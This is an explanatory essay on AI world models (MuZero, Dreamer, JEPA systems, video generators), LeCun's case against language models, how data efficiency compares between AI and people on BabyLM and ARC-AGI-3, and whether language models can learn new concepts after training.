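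To choose a move in a board game, MuZero runs 800 simulations of possible sequences of moves and replies, concentrating on the most promising lines. The training program then compares MuZero's predictions for the next five moves with the actual rewards, the final result and the moves the search favored, and adjusts all three functions together to reduce the errors. More accurate initial predictions improve the next search, which then provides better moves to learn from.

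MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, though AlphaZero, an earlier superhuman program, had been given the rules. On 57 Atari video games, MuZero's median score was about 20 times a human tester's, with both measured as gains over random play. The learned model clearly helped. A similar network trained on Ms. Pac-Man without a model or search learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score.

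But MuZero's model is narrow, because its hidden states only have to contain what matters for the score of one game. They need not resemble the board or the screen. In 2023 Jinke He and colleagues found that MuZero's predictions were unreliable for courses of action unlike those it would normally choose. This fits the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which guarantees a full model only for agents that can pursue many goals.

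### Practice in imagination

Dreamer, a series of agents that Danijar Hafner and others developed, uses its world model mainly for practice. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, which learns by repeating four steps:

1. The agent acts in the real environment, and the computer stores the images, actions and rewards.
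2. The world model learns from these records to compress each image into a short code and to predict the next code and reward from the agent's action. It also has to reconstruct the image from the code, so the code must keep most of what the image shows.
3. Starting from a stored moment, the world model imagines the next 16 steps. A network called the actor chooses the actions, and another called the critic estimates how much reward will follow.
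4. The training program makes the actor's choices more likely if they led to more reward than the critic expected, and less likely if they led to less.

When Dreamer acts in the real environment, its actor chooses actions without looking ahead. In the terms of Daw's game, Dreamer acts on habit, but it forms the habit by practising in a model. MuZero plans before each action, as Daw's planners do.

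The third version of Dreamer learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. Its best-known result is in Minecraft, where a player who wants a diamond must first collect wood, make tools and complete a chain of other steps. Every Dreamer agent trained on the game found a diamond within 100 million steps, with no human examples. This took nine days on one graphics processor. An earlier OpenAI system had learned from recordings of people and then used 720 processors for nine days. Still, 100 million steps is about 58 days of continuous play, while an experienced person needs about 20 minutes. The researchers also used a version of the game with blocks that were easier to break.

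Learning to reconstruct images contributed far more to Dreamer's performance than learning to predict rewards. This supports the idea that an agent can learn most of what it needs by modelling its surroundings, before it knows what will be rewarded. Dreamer can also learn quickly on a physical robot. In 2022 Philipp Wu and colleagues used it to train a four-legged robot, which started on its back and learned to roll over, stand and walk in about an hour.

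Practising on real equipment can be dangerous, so Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained Dreamer 4 to play Minecraft without interacting with the game. Its world model first learned to predict video by training on 2,541 hours of recorded play. The researchers then trained the agent to copy the players' actions and to recognise success at 20 tasks. Finally, the agent practised by reinforcement learning inside the world model's predictions.

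The researchers tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 hour-long games of Minecraft. It made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, in 29% of them and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent built on Gemma 3, a Google language model that also accepts images, learned to copy the same recorded gameplay and made the pickaxe in 11%. Part of Dreamer's advantage came from practising inside its world model, but its representations also worked better than Gemma's when both agents only copied the recordings. This is one of the fairest comparisons between the two approaches so far, but it covers only Minecraft, and Gemma 3 is a small language model by current standards.

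Dreamer 4 also needed few records of which keys the players had pressed. When trained with these records for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of video, it predicted the effects of actions nearly as well as with records for all of them. This ability carried over to parts of Minecraft that look very different and for which it was trained only on video. If this works outside games, developers could use the enormous amount of online video that has no record of anyone's actions.

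Researchers are now trying similar methods on robots. *Dream to Remember* (2026) trains robots on simulated attempts at tasks, generated by an older Dreamer world model, to teach them new tasks and keep them from forgetting old ones. Another world model in the same study often failed to generate a successful attempt at an unfamiliar task, so it was useful only for rehearsing old ones.

### Why LeCun doesn't predict pixels

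LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes a design for a whole agent. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts the results of possible actions. A cost module scores the predicted outcomes. Part of the cost module is built in, somewhat like pain or hunger, and part learns to anticipate future costs. An actor then searches for the actions with the lowest total cost. The design also includes a short-term memory and a module that adjusts the others to suit the task.

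LeCun wants the agent to plan at several levels of detail. Someone travelling from New York to Paris can decide to take a flight without first working out how to reach the airport, let alone which muscles to move. Nobody has built the complete agent. Most of the published work concerns the world model, which uses a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA.

A JEPA predicts an abstract description of what will happen instead of a picture of it. In a video of someone throwing a ball in a park, a good model should predict where the ball will go, but nobody could predict the movement of every leaf. A network scored on every pixel during training has to use much of its capacity on the leaves, which an abstract description can leave out.

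Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, applied the method to more than a million hours of internet video. During training, they hid parts of each clip and minimised

‖P(Δ, E(x)) − sg(Ē(y))‖₁

Here x is the clip with parts hidden, y is the complete clip, and Δ gives the positions of the hidden parts. The encoder E turns video into lists of numbers, and the predictor P uses these to predict the numbers for the hidden parts. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the prediction and the target.

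The error would also be zero if the encoder gave every video the same numbers, but those numbers would be useless. Researchers call this collapse. Assran and colleagues prevent it in two ways. The symbol sg means that the training program treats the target as fixed, so it can't reduce the error by changing the target to match the prediction. The target also comes from a separate encoder, Ē, whose weights are a running average of E's weights and therefore change slowly.

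These measures work, but researchers don't fully understand why. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, who include LeCun, penalise collapse directly:

loss = ‖predicted next code − actual next code‖² + λ × SIGReg(codes)

The codes are the encoder's descriptions of successive images, and λ sets the strength of the second term, SIGReg. SIGReg is small when the codes for different images are spread out in a bell curve in every direction. In practice, the program checks 1,024 random directions. If all the codes were the same, SIGReg would be high. The resulting model has only 15 million weights and trains on one graphics processor in a few hours. It did well at simple simulated tasks, such as pushing a block into position, but it plans only a short way ahead.

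### From internet video to a robot arm

A model trained only on video can't predict what a robot's commands will do. Assran and colleagues therefore kept V-JEPA 2's encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on about 62 hours of video of a robot arm, along with a record of the arm's movements. The training data did not include the robot's task or whether it had succeeded.

To use this model, a person gives the robot a photograph of the desired result. The planner encodes the photograph and the current camera image as descriptions, generates 800 random candidate actions and predicts the description that would result from each. It keeps the candidates whose predictions are closest to the description of the goal and generates new ones similar to them. After ten rounds, the robot carries out the best action, takes a new camera image and plans again.

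The researchers tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data, running each task ten times in each. For comparison, they tested Octo, a controller that learns by imitating recorded robot movements. The table shows average success rates.

| | Reach a position | Grasp a cup | Grasp a box | Pick up and place a cup | Pick up and place a box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
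| V-JEPA 2 | 100% | 65% | 25% | 80% | 65% |
| Octo | 100% | 15% | 0% | 15% | 10% |

They also planned with Cosmos, a video generator from Nvidia, which took four minutes to choose each action, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds. At those speeds, an attempt to pick up and place an object takes about five minutes with V-JEPA 2 and more than an hour with Cosmos, which never succeeded at the task.

V-JEPA 2 had more help than the table shows. The researchers gave it three photographs for picking up and placing an object, showing the grasp, the approach and the final position. They also tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well. Planning further ahead is hard because errors accumulate from one prediction to the next, and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

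Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) addressed some of these limits at Meta in *RoboJEPA*. They trained their models on 6,692 hours of robot activity from 12 kinds of robot and gave the planner only one photograph, of the final result. Their largest model, with 8 billion weights, succeeded at 67% of grasps and 50% of lifts, but only 27% of attempts to pick up an object and place it somewhere. They also tested π0.5, a controller that is built on a language model and takes typed instructions. It succeeded at 5% of grasps and no lifts, but 53% of pick-and-place attempts. They suspect it did badly at lifting because words such as "lift" were rare in its training data. They warn against comparing the two systems directly, since they were trained differently and given different kinds of instruction.

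Their more important finding may be that JEPA models improve predictably with computing power. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion weights accurately predicted the errors of models with 4 and 8 billion. In simulation, the models learned abilities in a regular order as training increased: first moving the arm, then moving it while holding something, then avoiding obstacles, and finally pushing objects. But the curve suggests that the models have learned nearly all they can from the current data, so making them bigger will not help much without more varied recordings.

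A better planner can also help. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that estimates how likely each candidate action is, instead of scoring it by how close the predicted outcome is to the goal. It does this in a single pass through the network, without simulating the steps in between. On a real robot arm, it completed 85 of 100 trials from a photograph of the goal, compared with 60 for the usual method. It completed 94 with typed instructions instead, so a JEPA planner no longer needs a photograph.

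The two approaches are also becoming less distinct. *Vision-Predictor-Action* (2026) describes robot controllers that combine a language model with a JEPA, using the JEPA either to predict what will happen or only to improve the controller's vision. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to a language model to answer questions about videos.

### Worlds made of video

Google DeepMind announced Genie 3 in August 2025. The model predicts pixels, one frame after another, as the user moves around a scene. The scene stays fairly consistent for a few minutes, although the model's memory of things that go out of view lasts only about a minute. The company has placed its SIMA agent in these scenes to practise pursuing simple goals.

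A video can look convincing and still be an inaccurate prediction. According to Hafner and colleagues, models such as Genie 3 still struggle with the precise physics of objects. Genie 3's users can move the camera and press one general "interact" button, which isn't enough to practise something like tying a knot. Running a single scene also takes many processors.

Hafner and colleagues compared Dreamer 4 with other video models by having a person try 16 tasks inside each model's version of Minecraft, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The person could do 14 of them in Dreamer 4 and five in Oasis, a commercial model. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis often filled in a large structure the player hadn't built, presumably because players in its training videos tended to continue building. But Dreamer 4 could use only the last 9.6 seconds of play, and it sometimes changed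 objects in the player's inventory into others.

In 2024 Bingyi Kang and colleagues trained video generators on simulated balls to find the source of such errors. The generators were accurate for balls like those in the training videos. But if those videos included only slow and fast balls, a ball at medium speed would slow down or speed up until it matched one of them. The generators seemed to be imitating the most similar training example instead of applying a law of motion.

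For a robot, these errors can build on each other. *Robots Need More than VLA and World Models* (2026) points out that a false prediction can lead to a bad action, which puts the robot in a less familiar situation, where the next prediction is likely to be worse. As remedies, it discusses having the model estimate how confident it is and combining the model with a conventional physics simulation. The second remedy resembles Tenenbaum's prototype with the falling blocks.

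### LeCun's case and his company

LeCun's case against language models starts with what AI still can't do. He says language models can pass a bar exam, but no household robot can clear a table and load the dishwasher the first time someone asks, as a ten-year-old can. No car can learn to drive in about 20 hours, as a teenager can. In a July 2026 talk, reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he granted that language models are useful but argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from text.

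AMI Labs, the company Yann LeCun left Meta to build, has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). It has no product yet. Its head of world models said in September that it was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch article. The company has explored uses in manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors.

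Much of the published research comes from LeCun's university collaborators. Tech Times describes papers from May 2026 that support JEPA in theory but find that current models are brittle. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) reports on a world model that can adjust while it plans, for example when the lighting changes or an object is lighter than expected. According to Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (2026), LeCun and Randall Balestriero reported in October that a small model formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger. This is evidence that how well a model represents the world doesn't depend only on its size, but a better representation is useful to an agent only if it leads to better actions.

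LeCun has many competitors. Meta kept developing JEPA after he left, as *RoboJEPA* shows. Google DeepMind has Genie and Dreamer, Nvidia has Cosmos, and World Labs has Marble. Some newcomers to the field come from language model research. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) profiles Louis Castricato, who had studied language models for more than seven years when he began to feel he was reaching a dead end.

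### Are language models really stuck?

LeCun is right that robots learn chores slowly, but so do robots with explicit world models. V-JEPA 2 was trained on a million hours of video and still failed to grasp a box in three of four attempts. Wu's robot is a partial exception because it learned to walk in only an hour, but walking is one simple skill, and there is no sign that learning it would help the robot load a dishwasher. LeCun's examples show that AI in general lacks something people have, but not that an explicit world model would supply it.

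LeCun's criticism also applies best to models trained only on text, and many current language models learn from images and video too. Developers turn such models into robot controllers by training them on recordings of robot movements. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots controlled by its model π0.5 tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had never been in. LeCun could answer that these controllers mostly imitate, and that a robot which can't predict the results of its actions will fail when the recordings contain nothing similar. This is plausible, and the grasping and lifting results in *RoboJEPA* fit it, but the pick-and-place results count against it.

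No explicit world model yet comes close to the best language models at general work. The systems described here play games, generate scenes or move objects. None can write a large program or plan a research project, and it is not obvious how they would learn to. One difficulty is that a photograph can show a robot where to put a cup but can't specify a goal such as finding a mistake in a contract.

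This may be partly because developers have spent little on them. Training the largest RoboJEPA model took about a third as much computation as training GPT-3 did in 2020, not counting the earlier training of its encoder. GPT-3 couldn't do most office work either. But language models became useful for many kinds of work as they grew, while the evidence that JEPA improves with scale is so far limited to robot arms.

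The best evidence that explicit world models are the next step would be a comparison with language-model controllers that used the same robots, recordings and computing power. The explicit world models would have to do better on a wide range of chores, including those that language-model controllers already do well, and keep their lead as both kinds of system grew. It would be even more impressive if a robot with an explicit world model learned a new chore in a few minutes in an unfamiliar home, since that would answer LeCun's complaint using the method he favors.

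If explicit world models succeeded only with robots, they would be the next step in robotics. To be the next step in AI as a whole, they would also have to help with work such as software engineering or running a project, where an agent must predict what people, organisations and computers will do over days or weeks. A hybrid system might be the first to do this work well, and both sides could then claim to have been right. To settle the matter, researchers would have to remove the explicit world model from the hybrid and measure how much worse it performed.

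Even then, the result would be little evidence about Byrnes's undiscovered learning method. MuZero was already planning with a learned model in 2019, and MuZero, Dreamer and the JEPA systems all learn by backpropagation, as language models do.

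## How much more data does an AI system need than a person?

People who think the brain has a better way of learning than today's neural networks often point to how little data it needs. Researchers call a learner more sample-efficient if it needs less data or experience to reach a given level of skill. Estimates of how far AI trails humans in sample efficiency range from a factor of a million to almost nothing, mostly because people count different things.

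### Counting words

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that children hear between 2 million and 7 million words a year. That comes to between 24 million and 84 million words by age 12.

In his June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel uses a higher estimate of how many words a person takes in. He supposes that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that makes 210 million words, which he rounds to 200 million tokens, the words and word fragments that language models work with. He estimates that leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and calls the difference close to a million-fold. The ratio is 50,000 for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and reaches a million only at 200 trillion.

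### Counting bytes

Yann LeCun objects that words are a tiny part of what a child takes in. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimates that the two optic nerves together carry about 2 megabytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

A token of English text takes about four bytes, so 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens come to between 0.4 × 10¹⁴ and 4 × 10¹⁴ bytes. By this measure, a four-year-old has taken in about as much data as a leading language model. LeCun sees this as a reason to train AI on video.

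But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child who stares at a blank wall for an hour still receives about 7 gigabytes. Patel counts sensory data too, but estimates only tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, so language models would still use roughly 100 to 10,000 times as much. A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* cites an estimate of sensory input about 60 times LeCun's rate. Nobody knows how much of the data in any of these estimates is redundant.

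In another comment there, Steven Byrnes estimates that more than 99% of sensory data is visual. But people who are blind from birth are just as intelligent as sighted people, so the volume of visual data can't explain human intelligence. He adds that anyone who counts what a child sees should also count the images that AI models train on.

This is a good answer to LeCun's calculation, but it doesn't show that only words matter. Blind children still handle objects and move around, which adds little data. They can also choose what to learn next by asking a question or repeating an action, such as dropping a spoon.

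### What a network can learn from a child's share of text

Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train the best language model on roughly as many words as a child hears. Entrants may use up to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller version. More than half of the original training text was speech, including film subtitles and conversations. The main test has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the keys to the cupboard are rusty" and "the keys to the cupboard is rusty". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

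The first winner came within about three percentage points of people on this test. It also scored better overall than Meta's Llama 2, which learned from trillions of words. So a network doesn't need trillions of words to learn most grammar. But the winner went through its text more than 450 times, processing some 45 billion words in total. Warstadt and colleagues, who include the organisers, admit that children don't learn this way. The organisers later set a limit of ten passes. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), they still don't limit computing power.

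*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviewed three editions of the competition and related experiments. The best model scored 81% with 10 million words and 86% with 100 million, compared with about 90% for an individual person. Small models did much worse on harder constructions. They barely beat chance at forming questions correctly, whether trained on 10 million words or 50 million. English speakers turn "the boy who is tall is happy" into "is the boy who is tall happy?", although moving the first "is" would be a simpler rule. Children have roughly adult grammar by about age five.

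Making the data more like a child's experience has helped surprisingly little. Models trained on speech to children do about as well on the main test as models trained on Wikipedia, and Bazin and colleagues conclude that networks and children probably learn in different ways. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that adding images didn't help either. This counts somewhat against the idea that children learn language quickly because they can see what people are talking about, though entrants may not have found a good way to combine images and text. Models trained with more computing power did tend to score higher, even when the amount of text was fixed.

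These results suggest that developers can partly replace text with computation, at least for grammar. However, a model with a perfect score on these tests would still encode far less about the world than a five-year-old knows.

### People and AI in unfamiliar games

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In each puzzle of his first test, ARC-AGI-1, the solver sees a few coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. In a 2020 competition, the best program solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind, which take people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first test and 95.8% on the second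 in November 2026.

Practice on similar puzzles may account for some of this success. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on its newest test, reports that Google's Gemini 3 correctly called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, although it had received the grids as numbers, with no mention of the test or of colours. It had evidently seen ARC puzzles in training. Developers can also have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, then train it on the solutions.

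ARC-AGI-3, the set of games without instructions, is meant to make such preparation harder. It has 135 games, 110 of them private. The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours, and the player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a square. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to avoid resemblance to existing games. They also ruled out levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 tries.

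The score for each level depends on the number of moves:

level score = (median person's moves ÷ AI's moves)²

An AI system that takes twice as many moves as the median person on a level scores 25% for it, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. The extra credit for taking fewer moves than people is capped, and later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count, so a model can think for any length of time between them without lowering its score.

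ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean that a typical person can solve all of them. It tested each game on about ten members of the public and accepted the game if at least two finished it. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, among the 25 public games, everyone finished the easiest one, but only two of 14 people finished one of the hardest. People finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. The median also leaves out anyone who failed the level. *momom2's shortform* complains that this method guarantees high human scores and penalizes AI systems for anything below them.

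The complaint is fair. Because the models were compared with people who had succeeded, the tiny scores of early 2026 exaggerated AI's disadvantage, and the later scores are more impressive than they look.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
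| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

Part of September's jump probably came from a change in test conditions, since GPT-6 Astra did much worse when it could keep only its own notes. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes this criticism. But people remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so a test that lets a model do the same seems fairer. Cheaper models remain far behind. Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, scored 89% on ARC-AGI-1 but under 3% on ARC-AGI-3.

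Under the better conditions, GPT-6 Astra used about half as many moves per level as the median person. It kept track of each game in a compact notation of its own. In a separate test, ARC Prize let it write and run code. For a maze with guards, it wrote programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the guards' patrols, and it wrote another to check its predictions against what happened. Some agents on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* had used the same approach earlier in the summer, with self-reported scores of 99% or more on the public games. In these cases, a language model built an explicit world model from a small amount of experience, without anyone designing one for that game.

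The games therefore show that a large gap in sample efficiency closed within six months, but AI was still expensive. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt, plus $5 if they finished.

### Does a fair comparison remove the gap?

Adults bring prior knowledge to unfamiliar games, as they do to Frostbite. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a 2018 experiment in which Rachit Dubey and colleagues disguised the ladders, monsters and other objects in a simple video game. People took more than 20 minutes to finish the disguised version, compared with under two minutes for the original. A network trained from scratch has no prior knowledge of such objects, so comparing it with an adult greatly exaggerates the difference in how well they learn.

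The same goes for LeCun's teenage drivers, who have watched things move for 16 years before their first lesson. Byrnes accepts this but offers a fairer comparison. Even after the equivalent of 18 years of playing games, watching videos and reading books, no existing general learning program could learn to drive from 30 hours in a car. If one could, he argues, Waymo and Tesla would have used it. The post's author gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing method could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That version would need more than a thousand times the memory of a Tesla's computer. Until somebody tries this, Byrnes has the stronger argument about driving.

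The natural comparison for a trained language model is an educated adult. Patel says the model still needs far more data to learn each additional skill. Companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes for a single kind of work, such as polishing Word documents, and a model may attempt each practice task hundreds or thousands of times. A programmer doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. Patel also thinks better data explains most recent progress. Open models trail the leading ones by only about four months, and he argues that their developers can copy data from a public model's answers much more easily than they can copy training methods.

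This is hard to reconcile with the games, where a trained model needed less experience than people did. The difference may be that the model learned each game within its context window, without any change to its weights. Language models have been able to learn from a few examples this way since GPT-3. When a task fits in the window and mistakes are easy to notice, the best models may now need no more experience than an adult. Learning to polish documents to a client's taste offers less clear feedback, and a company wants the model to keep the skill. Outsiders also can't easily tell how many similar games GPT-6 had practised in training. If it had practised many, it had far more experience than its small number of moves suggests.

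### Can developers make more data?

When a computer can simulate a task, an AI system can get a lot of practice quickly. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned the strategy game StarCraft II from about 18 years of recorded human play followed by 13,300 years of play against itself, while people can become competitive in under a year. A developer who wants a strong player may not care about the difference, because the simulated games took far less than 13,300 years to run.

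Byrnes thinks the amount of simulated practice matters when the question is how the brain works. AlphaZero played about 40 million games against itself. Even if a later program could learn the rules from 100 real games and simulate the rest, he would regard the 40 million as an important fact about how the program learns. A person who replays a chess game mentally has to stop paying attention to something else, so people don't have time for millions of imaginary games.

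Simulation is less useful when the work depends on details of one workplace. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), Patel recalls a dinner with a biologist whose job included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher there said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel replies that it isn't worth building a separate training process for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. People are valuable because they can learn such tasks from a colleague's explanation.

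A reader of the essay answered that thousands of copies of a model could work in different places and pool what they learned. Together they might need 1,000 times as much data as a person and still learn a new job sooner. The reader conceded that this wouldn't work for learning to win a war, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars.

### Would a bigger network learn more like a person?

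Bigger networks learn more from the same text. Patel puts leading models at roughly 5 trillion weights, far fewer than the brain's 100 trillion synapses, so perhaps they are just too small. To check, he uses a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to several hundred language models in 2022:

error = E + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. The second term is the error from having too few weights, and the third is the error from having too little text. When a developer divides a computing budget between weights and text in the best way, the second term makes up about 45% of the sum of these two terms.

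An infinitely large network would reduce the second term to zero. The third term could then be 1.8 times larger for the same total error, so the developer could train on about 8.5 times less text. Patel rounds this to ten. Since people seem to need thousands of times less data, he concludes that they must be on a different curve.

The calculation is right for networks trained in the usual way if the formula holds far beyond the models it was based on, the largest of which had about 16 billion weights. It can't predict the results of a different training method.

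In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern (2024) proposes training an enormous network on a small, varied and carefully filtered collection of data, adjusting its weights by unusually large amounts at each step. The large adjustments are supposed to push the network away from solutions that rely on memorised details until it finds one that captures the general rule. Something similar happens in small networks, where a network that has memorised a list of sums may, after much more training, suddenly start getting new sums right.

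A network trained in Gwern's way would do badly until late in its training and remember little of what it had read. People also take years to grow up and forget most of what they read, but they can apply what they learn to unfamiliar cases. Gwern suggests testing the idea by training networks of several trillion weights for relatively few steps, then giving them arithmetic problems and pictures altered to fool ordinary networks. Gwern rates the idea "unlikely". If it were right, the brain's advantage would come mainly from its size and training settings, and there would be less need for the undiscovered algorithm that Byrnes expects.

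### A missing mechanism or a higher bill?

Patel thinks AI companies can make a lot of money without closing the gap. A company can train a model on every public program on GitHub once and spread the cost over billions of conversations, whereas a person who had to read all that code before writing anything useful would never be worth training. But in June Patel still expected demand for human software engineers to be higher in 2028 than it was at the time, partly because they so often face unfamiliar problems. By November he had become much more optimistic about AI.

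The amount of data that language models use doesn't by itself show that they lack a mechanism the brain has. Developers had little reason to use less text while it was plentiful, and they usually prefer a smaller network trained on more text because it is cheaper to run. BabyLM is a better test because it holds the amount of text roughly constant. The gap in grammar between its models and children is much smaller than the ratio of words would suggest, but the models still make mistakes in forming questions that five-year-olds form correctly. Since the entrants trained small networks on university budgets, these failures may be due more to the budgets than to the method.

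Driving and robotics are better evidence that AI systems lack something, because developers there have had both the money and strong reasons to reduce the data they need. But the missing piece could be a new learning algorithm, better training signals or simply a much larger network. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that most of the plausible remedies would use more computing power than today's leading systems, in which case developers would need less data but more computation.

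A developer can make up for inefficient learning by spending more if it can buy examples, simulate the task or deploy many copies of the system, but not if the relevant experience doesn't exist yet. In the first week of an epidemic caused by a new virus, for example, there are only a few cases to learn from.

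## Can a language model learn new concepts after its training ends?

A doctor treating patients in that first week would soon think differently about the disease, and would carry what she learned into the next outbreak. A language model can read the same case notes, but reading them doesn't change its weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares such a model to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories, so he tattoos clues on his body.

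Steven Byrnes argued in March 2026 that longer context windows or better notes can help a language model keep track of new information but can't help it build new understanding. He thinks the many people who treat learning after training as a memory problem have missed the hard part. He also argued that imitating people who learn won't teach a model to learn as they do.

### Why copying a learner may not be enough

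Byrnes sets a high standard for continual learning. His examples are AlphaZero after a million games against itself and a person after 20 years in a new career. In both cases, earlier learning makes later learning possible, and the learner discovers things that nobody demonstrated. A 15-year-old could not use notes to skip the 20 years it takes to become a world expert.

Suppose a network built like a language model is trained to predict another program's moves at every stage as that program learns the Atari game Breakout. The program starts by playing at random and improves over a million steps of reinforcement learning, each of which changes its weights. The developer then freezes the network's weights and lets the network play. Byrnes expects it to be a decent copy of the beginner or the expert, but he doesn't expect it to keep improving for another ten million moves until it plays better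 than anything in its training data. To do that, it would have to reproduce in its activations, the temporary numbers it computes as it runs, what the program achieved by repeatedly changing its weights.

This would be possible with unlimited computing power, because an ideal imitator could evaluate every program that might have produced the moves, including the learning program itself. A real network is limited to what its own layers can compute. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out where a large learning algorithm ends up after millions of steps is to run it.

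In 2022 Michael Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network on the learning histories of reinforcement learning programs, and it then improved at new tasks with its weights frozen. This appears to be a counterexample, but Byrnes thinks the network may have learned good strategies for that kind of task instead of learning how to learn. Similarly, someone who watches a friend spend an hour working out how to beat a video game boss may then beat it in five minutes because they have learned about that boss, not because they have become better at learning.

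He suggests ending the training histories well before the teacher reaches its best and checking whether the imitator overtakes it. A commenter on his post cited a later study as proof that this happens, but conceded after going through its graphs with Byrnes that one of them didn't show it. Another commenter built a small network that imitated a learner for 50 steps of a simple gambling problem, and reported that it went on learning correctly up to step 100. That is encouraging, but the problem requires little more than a running tally of what each option has paid.

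The argument applies only to networks whose weights are frozen. Byrnes accepts that a language model would count as a continual learner by his definition if it kept retraining itself on its own output. He doubts this would produce useful new concepts for long, but he gives no argument and says time will tell.

### A model that has never heard of linear algebra

In his best-known example, Byrnes imagines training a language model on text with linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) and everything that depends on it removed. The trained model then gets a pile of linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes predicts that it could not answer difficult questions that the books don't answer, or add anything to the field.

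This is difficult because the concepts depend on one another. For example, an eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix lengthens, shortens or flips without otherwise changing its direction. A reader who doesn't know how a matrix acts on a vector can't understand that definition. A student who starts with the same books also finds most of them "gobbledygook". But unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed, her brain changes as she works, and after some weeks she can understand a page that meant nothing to her before.

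GPT-3 had 96 layers, and each layer works from the results of the one below. A layer can also use what lower layers computed about earlier words, but results never pass back down. Layer 7's results for the 12th word, for example, can't reach layer 4 at the 72nd. A longer text therefore lets the network do more computation in parallel, but not more steps in sequence. If understanding eigenvectors takes more successive steps than the network has layers, the network can't come to understand them by reading, however long the text is.

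Ordinary training has no such limit, because each change to the weights builds on the previous one. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022 that a network's layers can imitate a few such changes while the network processes text. Byrnes accepts this, and thinks the imitation might reproduce what people learn in a minute but not what they learn in years.

A model can take more steps in sequence if it writes out its reasoning. Each word it produces goes back in at the bottom layer, so 1,000 words of reasoning allow GPT-3 up to 96,000 steps. But only the word goes back, and a choice among 100,000 possible words or fragments carries at most about 17 bits, while the top layer's activity consists of thousands of numbers. Byrnes adds that the model's own reasoning is just more text in the context window, like another chapter of the textbook. If no textbook could explain eigenvectors to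 this model in a single pass through its layers, its own notes couldn't either.

### Can written reasoning do the work of new weights?

In the strongest reply, a commenter named Alex argued that stored activations can do much of what changed weights do. A language model keeps the activations it computed for earlier words and uses them to produce the next one. Suppose it infers that a matrix is a way of transforming vectors, and writes this down. When its early layers process that sentence, they can form a representation of the idea, perhaps at the full stop. The model can then build the next idea from that representation as it processes later words.

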